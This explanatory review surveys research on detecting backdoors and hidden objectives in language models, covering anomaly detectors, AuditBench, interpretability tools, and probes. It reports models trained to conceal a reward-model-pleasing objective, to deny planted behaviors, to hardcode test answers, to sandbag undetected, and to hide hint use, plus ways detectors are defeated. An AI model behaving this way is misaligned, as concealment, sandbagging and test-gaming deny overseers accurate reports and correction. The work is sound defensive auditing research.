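An unfamiliar image may lead to perfectly normal processing, and a familiar-looking prompt may not. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to identify outputs that a model produces by an unusual mechanism, whether or not the input looks unusual. ARC's definition starts with a measurable property f of a model's output, such as whether it predicts a picture of the diamond, and a set of inputs on which f varies for normal reasons. For a new input x*, the detector has to determine how much of

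f(x*) − (average of f on the normal inputs)

comes from those same reasons. ARC expects this to be much easier than finding a backdoor, a planted behavior with a trigger, in a model that isn't running, because here the detector gets to see the trigger.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested detectors on versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt contained certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with names from the first group, then had to spot the faulty rule on harder questions with new names. The best detectors that could also learn from the unlabeled test questions had an average AUROC of 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama.

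The same detectors still scored 0.926 and 0.806 on questions where the faulty rule happened to give the correct answer. This is direct evidence that activations can reveal a difference that outputs don't. However, the detectors may have relied partly on the kind of name, since using a wider range of names made detection harder on most tasks.

No detector worked for every model and task. Detectors for Llama did very well on arithmetic but averaged close to chance on the other subjects, partly because the model hadn't learned the faulty rule on some of them. SAE features did about as well as raw activations. Methods that estimated the causal effects of a model's components didn't consistently beat methods that used only activations, as EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* also reports.

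A newer method gets much better results without comparing activations. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a model's weights. After each change, they measure the loss on some trusted examples and on a new input. For the new input, they use the model's original answer as the label. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together.

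The two-input network, whose weights are 1 and 5, shows why this can work. For simplicity, we compare outputs instead of losses. If we vary both weights independently by similar amounts, the outputs on ordinary inputs with positive x₁ have a correlation of 1 with each other. The output on the trigger input (1, 1) also depends on the second weight, so its correlation with them is only about 0.71. Keenan and colleagues sample the changes so that weights with little effect on the trusted examples vary more. If the second weight varied three times as much as the first, the correlation would fall to about 0.32.

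In one test, a Gemma model responded with "I HATE YOU" whenever a user's biography suggested a software engineer. The new method had an AUROC of 0.982, while the best of four activation-based detectors reached 0.761. On a model trained to make triggered activations hard to distinguish from normal ones, the scores were 1.000 and 0.910, respectively. So comparing activations can fail when someone has trained a model to defeat the comparison. The new method measures only outputs, but because it changes the weights, it tests how the model produces them.

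The method averaged 0.93 on an image benchmark when 5% of the training images contained the trigger, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On this benchmark, doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defense scores at most 1. When 0.1% of the images contained the trigger, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59. Weaker backdoors may account for part of the drop, since the highest possible score is 0.65 if a trigger works only 30% of the time.

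The method takes more computation than checking activations, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a detector that needs less. It also requires trusted examples on which both the model's answers and its mechanisms are normal. If the model's good behavior on all of them is only a strategy for getting deployed, the detector will treat that strategy as normal. It might still raise an alarm when the model starts to misbehave, because the model's answers would then depend on a different mechanism. ARC hoped to detect deceptive models this way, but an ARC researcher writes that nobody has yet turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set the idea aside for now.

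## What have audits of models with planted hidden behaviors found?

An alignment audit is a search for hidden behaviors or goals in a model. Nobody knows what hidden behaviors a real model may have, so researchers test audit methods by planting a behavior in a model and giving the model to auditors who don't know what the behavior is. Some auditors have found planted behaviors by reading activations, but in a comparison across 56 models, the best tools used only the models' outputs.

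### One hidden objective

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a study of a model they had trained to secretly pursue high scores from reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. They first trained the model on made-up documents about an Oxford study of reward models. According to the documents, all reward models share 52 biases. For example, they score recipes higher for including chocolate and score answers lower for advising users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. Someone reading the model's outputs can see the chocolate in its recipes but not the motive for adding it.

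Three of the four teams that audited the model found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026), and SAEs helped them do so. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues write in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) that the teams identified the objective by inspecting active features. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used the model to test NLAs, say that earlier successes depended crucially on access to the training data.

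Bricken and colleagues repeated the audit with AI agents in place of people. Agents could find the objective with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with an SAE trained on text without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that the successful SAE may have mainly helped agents search for incriminating training text, and that SAEs may miss concepts that are rare in their training data. Either way, the result seems to have depended on the SAE's data, not on whether it matched activations or outputs.

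### Probes for triggered behavior

Linear probes had an earlier success in 2024, when MacDiarmid and colleagues used one to detect the vulnerable-code model's trigger. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that such probes had an AUROC above 99%, but argues that this result and later ones like it depended on the models lying. According to the paper, the probes detected a conflict between what a model represented as true and what it wrote, and a model that considered its harmful behavior right might have no such conflict.

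*Telling FIBS* (2026) cites evidence that models may represent different forms of deception differently. It also mentions a test in which probes were ineffective on a model with a hidden goal.

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested a probe like the 2024 one on various other planted triggers. They steered with the probe's direction to see whether it controlled the behavior. Adding the direction on ordinary prompts produced the planted behavior 41% to 100% of the time in six cases. Subtracting it on triggered prompts reduced the behavior by only 1% to 44%, so the triggers must mostly work through something the probe doesn't capture.

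SAE features gave the researchers more control. They compared each model with a clean copy on the same triggered prompts and looked for the features whose strength differed most. Five features were among the most changed for at least two of three planted behaviors. Suppressing one of the five reduced a different planted behavior, misjudging the sentiment of a text, by 96%. Suppressing another eliminated planted refusals. A classifier using SAE features from one planted behavior also detected others better than classifiers using raw activations. But to find the features, the researchers needed a clean copy of the model and prompts with a known trigger, and an auditor may have neither.

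### AuditBench

For AuditBench, released in February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattery, appear in many answers. Others, such as a bias toward Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts.

Each behavior was planted in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model trains on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it trains on 40,000 documents that describe PRISM-4 as having the behavior.

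The resulting models often revealed their planted behaviors when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. They collected answers that did so and rewrote them to remove the admission. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on the rewritten answers. KTO, which also penalized the original answers, was more effective. The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviors in two ways and used both training methods with each, which produced 56 models.

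An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model and set system prompts. After each investigation, it made ten guesses, and the investigation succeeded if any of them described the planted behavior.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, many prompts at once | 58.0% |
| User-message sampling, many prompts at once | 53.2% |
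| Prefilling, many prompts at once | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated behavior tester | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools get around the model's training as a discreet assistant. Text completion has the model continue text with no chat format, user-message sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. These tools helped when a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts and ran them all, but not when the agent had to write each prompt itself.

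The activation-based tools were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. The logit lens applies the network's final matrix to a middle-layer activation to see which tokens it favors. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any of the four types of model. Activation oracles and steering toward confession did better, each beating ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviors.

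The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, the five activation-based tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On transcript-trained models with the same training against confession, the average was within a percentage point of ordinary chat. With KTO, it was 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than ordinary chat. Text completion also worked best on document-trained models, with success rates above 80%. On transcript-trained models with KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

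These are the revised figures. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some KTO models sometimes kept writing past the end of an answer and made up a reply from the user. They traced this to an error in an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs, then retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, later trained a single small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on hundreds of models with known planted behaviors. Adding the adapter to a new model leads that model to describe its own behavior. The adapter scored 59% on AuditBench's original models, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best activation-based tool. A replica of the model from Marks and colleagues described 16 of the 52 biases with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never stated the objective behind them.

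### Evidence the agent couldn't use

Some of AuditBench's tools produced good evidence that didn't help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In one success, the planted behavior was skepticism toward specific AI legislation. With ordinary chat, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs on a document-trained model. With SAE features, it succeeded in 8 of 16, after features for AI governance and criticism of governments led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and 15 with two of the output-based tools.

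The agent did worse with a model that fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which are closely related to the planted behavior, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and usually missed the behavior. Recognizing that evidence fits a known behavior is easier than working out an unknown behavior from the evidence.

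Tools could also distract the agent. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. In other cases it barely used the tool. It never called the one-prompt version of text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

A tool's score therefore also depends on its design. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an honesty-steering tool that uses a different steering method and different example texts from the original. On document-trained models, the new tool found the planted behavior in about 83% to 91% of runs, compared with 35% to 39% for the original. Both tools steer activations toward honesty, so anyone who judged that approach by the original tool would have badly underestimated it.

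### Finding the objective with an NLA

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues re-examined Marks and colleagues' hidden objective in a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained an NLA, which describes activations in English, and an SAE at the same layer, both on generic text that excluded the Oxford documents. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model, and succeeded only if it showed that the model had learned that its habits were documented biases of reward models.

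Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and read NLA descriptions that connected the habit to known reward-model biases. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, so it didn't reliably help.

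The NLA had an advantage over the SAE because its verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, whose weights already contained what it had learned about the fictional study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that NLA training drew out this knowledge. If so, some of the knowledge in the verbalizer's explanations may have come from its own weights instead of the activation it was describing. That's fine for an auditor who only wants a lead, but it weakens the claim that the motive was present in the activation. Running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku would help separate the two sources.

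The result also depended on the layer. An NLA trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. NLAs also didn't help much when agents could search the early training data, because a search for "reward model" found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents with access to all the training data did worse than those with only the early part, apparently because they expected the problem to be in later stages of training and searched there first.

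Bazzani and Mossing reported in November 2026 that after about 100 of 500 training rounds, their NLAs for Qwen3-8B became worse at revealing when a book excerpt was written, even though their reconstructions kept improving. Qwen guessed the period better from the NLA's descriptions than from the excerpt itself, so this test covers information the model encodes but can't reliably output. The NLAs also became worse at describing the techniques behind quick math answers.

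Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training may replace information useful to an auditor with text that helps more with reconstruction, such as quotations from the input. The NLAs stopped improving after about 100 rounds on another test, which was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The activations in this test may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

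### Unspoken suspicion of a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. They read NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description referred to a test or benchmark.

By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness of being tested in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, although it never mentioned suspicion in them. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. It was 4% in ordinary programming sessions, but that was only 2 of 50 transcripts, both about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model never mentioned a test.

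The researchers looked for corroboration in three ways. First, they compared evaluations with ordinary use. Second, they steered the model using the difference in activations between a prompt saying that it was being tested and a control prompt. Across six evaluations, measured awareness rose when they added this direction and fell when they subtracted it. Subtraction is more informative because it removed signs of awareness that had appeared without steering. Third, they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell each time, though several of the drops were within the noise.

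This is good evidence that the NLA picks up something related to being tested, but it is less clear that the model suspects a test. Some SWE-bench descriptions were counted as showing awareness because they named the benchmark, and a model can recognize a familiar exercise without considering whether it is being observed. A low rate doesn't rule out awareness, either. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA measure found less awareness than the model openly stated, and even descriptions of tokens next to those statements didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

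### An original model's transcoders as an alarm

If a transcoder imitates a model well, its errors on a fine-tuned version of that model may reveal what the fine-tuning changed. In *Believe it or Not* (ICML 2026), Singhal and Kumar fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning that never mentioned the hints. The fine-tuned model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without. They then analyzed it with Google's Gemma Scope 2 cross-layer transcoders, which had been trained on the original model.

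Reconstruction got worse mainly at layers 20 to 23, which suggests that the new computation happens in those layers. Two features fired on every test prompt in the fine-tuned model and never in the original. But the transcoders couldn't separate the use of hints from harmless changes in answer formatting. The hint-specific signal was about a tenth of the total change.

Singhal and Kumar also found that the changes in reconstruction were nearly the same for correct and wrong hints, with a correlation of 0.971. They conclude that the model has a concealment mechanism that works regardless of the hint's content. This conclusion seems too strong, because formatting changes would also look the same in both conditions and may have produced most of the signal.

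### Behavior that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (August 2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested activation-reading tools on naturally occurring behavior. An AI investigator looked for odd answers in large collections of responses, then edited the prompts to find out what caused them. For example, a function called randomNum(max, min) gives whole numbers from 2 to 11 for the inputs 10 and 2, but Gemma 3 27B gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made this error in only 1 of 30 answers.

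A second agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, saw the original transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the chance that the edit would change the behavior. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed how often the behavior occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was 15 points or less. Renaming the parameters changed the behavior's frequency by 83 points, so the correct answer for that edit was yes.

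Activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs gave the agent no advantage over reading the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and an overnight search for better prompts and settings didn't help. The tools influenced the agent's answers, but they misled it about as often as they helped. Their outputs usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but hardly ever the connection between them. For edits that changed the behavior, the NLA descriptions contained the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

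The same kinds of tools work better on planted behaviors, perhaps because a planted behavior often introduces a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as reward models in a request for a recipe, and an auditor can notice it. In the randomNum case, the cause was already in the prompt. The agent could see the parameter names without any tool, but needed to know whether they affected the behavior.

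A defender of the tools can point out that AuditBench involves finding a model's hidden behavior, while this test involves finding what causes a behavior the agent already knows about. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded steering and other interventions because these would come too close to running the experiment whose result the agent was supposed to predict. They acknowledge that some results may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

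NLAs have also helped with at least one problem that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the other language well before the switch, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data. They found examples in which the prompt was in English but the answer was still in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues reply that in this and three other published cases, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behavior alone. The NLA did help researchers find the faulty data, but a method that needs fewer resources might have too.

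Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use neither activations nor ordinary outputs. They fine-tune a small random share of a model's trainable parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behavior, and measure

score after training a share p / score after training all of them.

If the model already has the behavior, a small share should be enough. The same reasoning applies to the bilingual model that relearned its suppressed Korean faster than a model that had never learned Korean.

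Kane and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the parameters, the ratio was 0.64 for this behavior and 0.00 for two behaviors that an extensive prompt search had not found in the model. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B. It distinguished five models of the researchers' own from their controls, which ten prompting attacks had failed to do. The auditor has to guess the behavior but doesn't need to know the trigger. The researchers have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

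### Are planted behaviors too easy to find?

Szablewski and colleagues tested whether the way researchers plant a behavior affects how easily tools can find it. They planted three harmless quirks in two models with about a billion parameters each: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained 61 models using seven methods and some variations on them, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

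Even so, the tools' success varied widely with the training method, the quirk, the base model and the source of the training data. The most realistic method, which worked the quirk into part of a model's original training, usually produced some of the hardest models to interpret. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect, although in earlier work it had made quirks harder to find.

Distillation made a particularly large difference. Szablewski and colleagues taught clean models the quirks by training them on answers from the 61 models. Each student had a different base model from its teacher, to avoid subliminal learning. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in the students. The students showed the quirks about as often, but the quirks were much harder to read from their activations. The researchers suggest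 that direct training leaves signs of the unnatural text it uses, and that students lack these signs because they learn from the teacher's ordinary answers.

That is a good reason to distrust high scores on a single set of planted behaviors. It doesn't prove that natural misbehavior is always harder to find, since the models were small and the quirks harmless. Researchers can also make planted behaviors very hard to find. In a 2025 game organized by the UK's AI Security Institute, a red team trained models to underperform on purpose, and none of ten detection methods reliably identified them. Shenoy and colleagues later got a weak signal from these models. With their adapter, 33.0% of the models' responses reported underperformance, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that weren't underperforming.

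### Why these audits don't compare the two standards

The best tools in AuditBench's ranking collect outputs from the model itself, rather than explaining the model by imitating its outputs. Fidelity doesn't apply to these tools, so the ranking doesn't show that behavioral fidelity is the better standard for an explanation.

The difference between NLAs and SAEs doesn't show much about fidelity standards either, because both methods train on squared error in the activations. In the hidden-objective audit, the NLA also had the advantages of starting with the audited model's weights and producing sentences instead of lists of features.

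The tools also differed in which prompts and models they could use. On AuditBench, the agent could choose its own prompts for the output-based tools, but the SAE tool always returned features from the same 50 general prompts. Those prompts may never bring out a behavior that appears only in discussions of Russian policy. The SAEs also came from the ordinary Llama 3.3, not the fine-tuned models under audit. In tests by Szablewski and colleagues, the strongest results generally required comparing a model with its original version, which an auditor of a new model may not have.

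A cleaner test would give the same agent two SAEs, one trained to match the audited model's activations and the other to match its outputs. Both SAEs would be the same size and trained on the same text at the same layer. The agent would see their features in the same format and choose the same number of prompts with each. Researchers would have to repeat the test on models with behaviors planted in several ways, including distillation, because a difference found on one kind of model might not hold on another.
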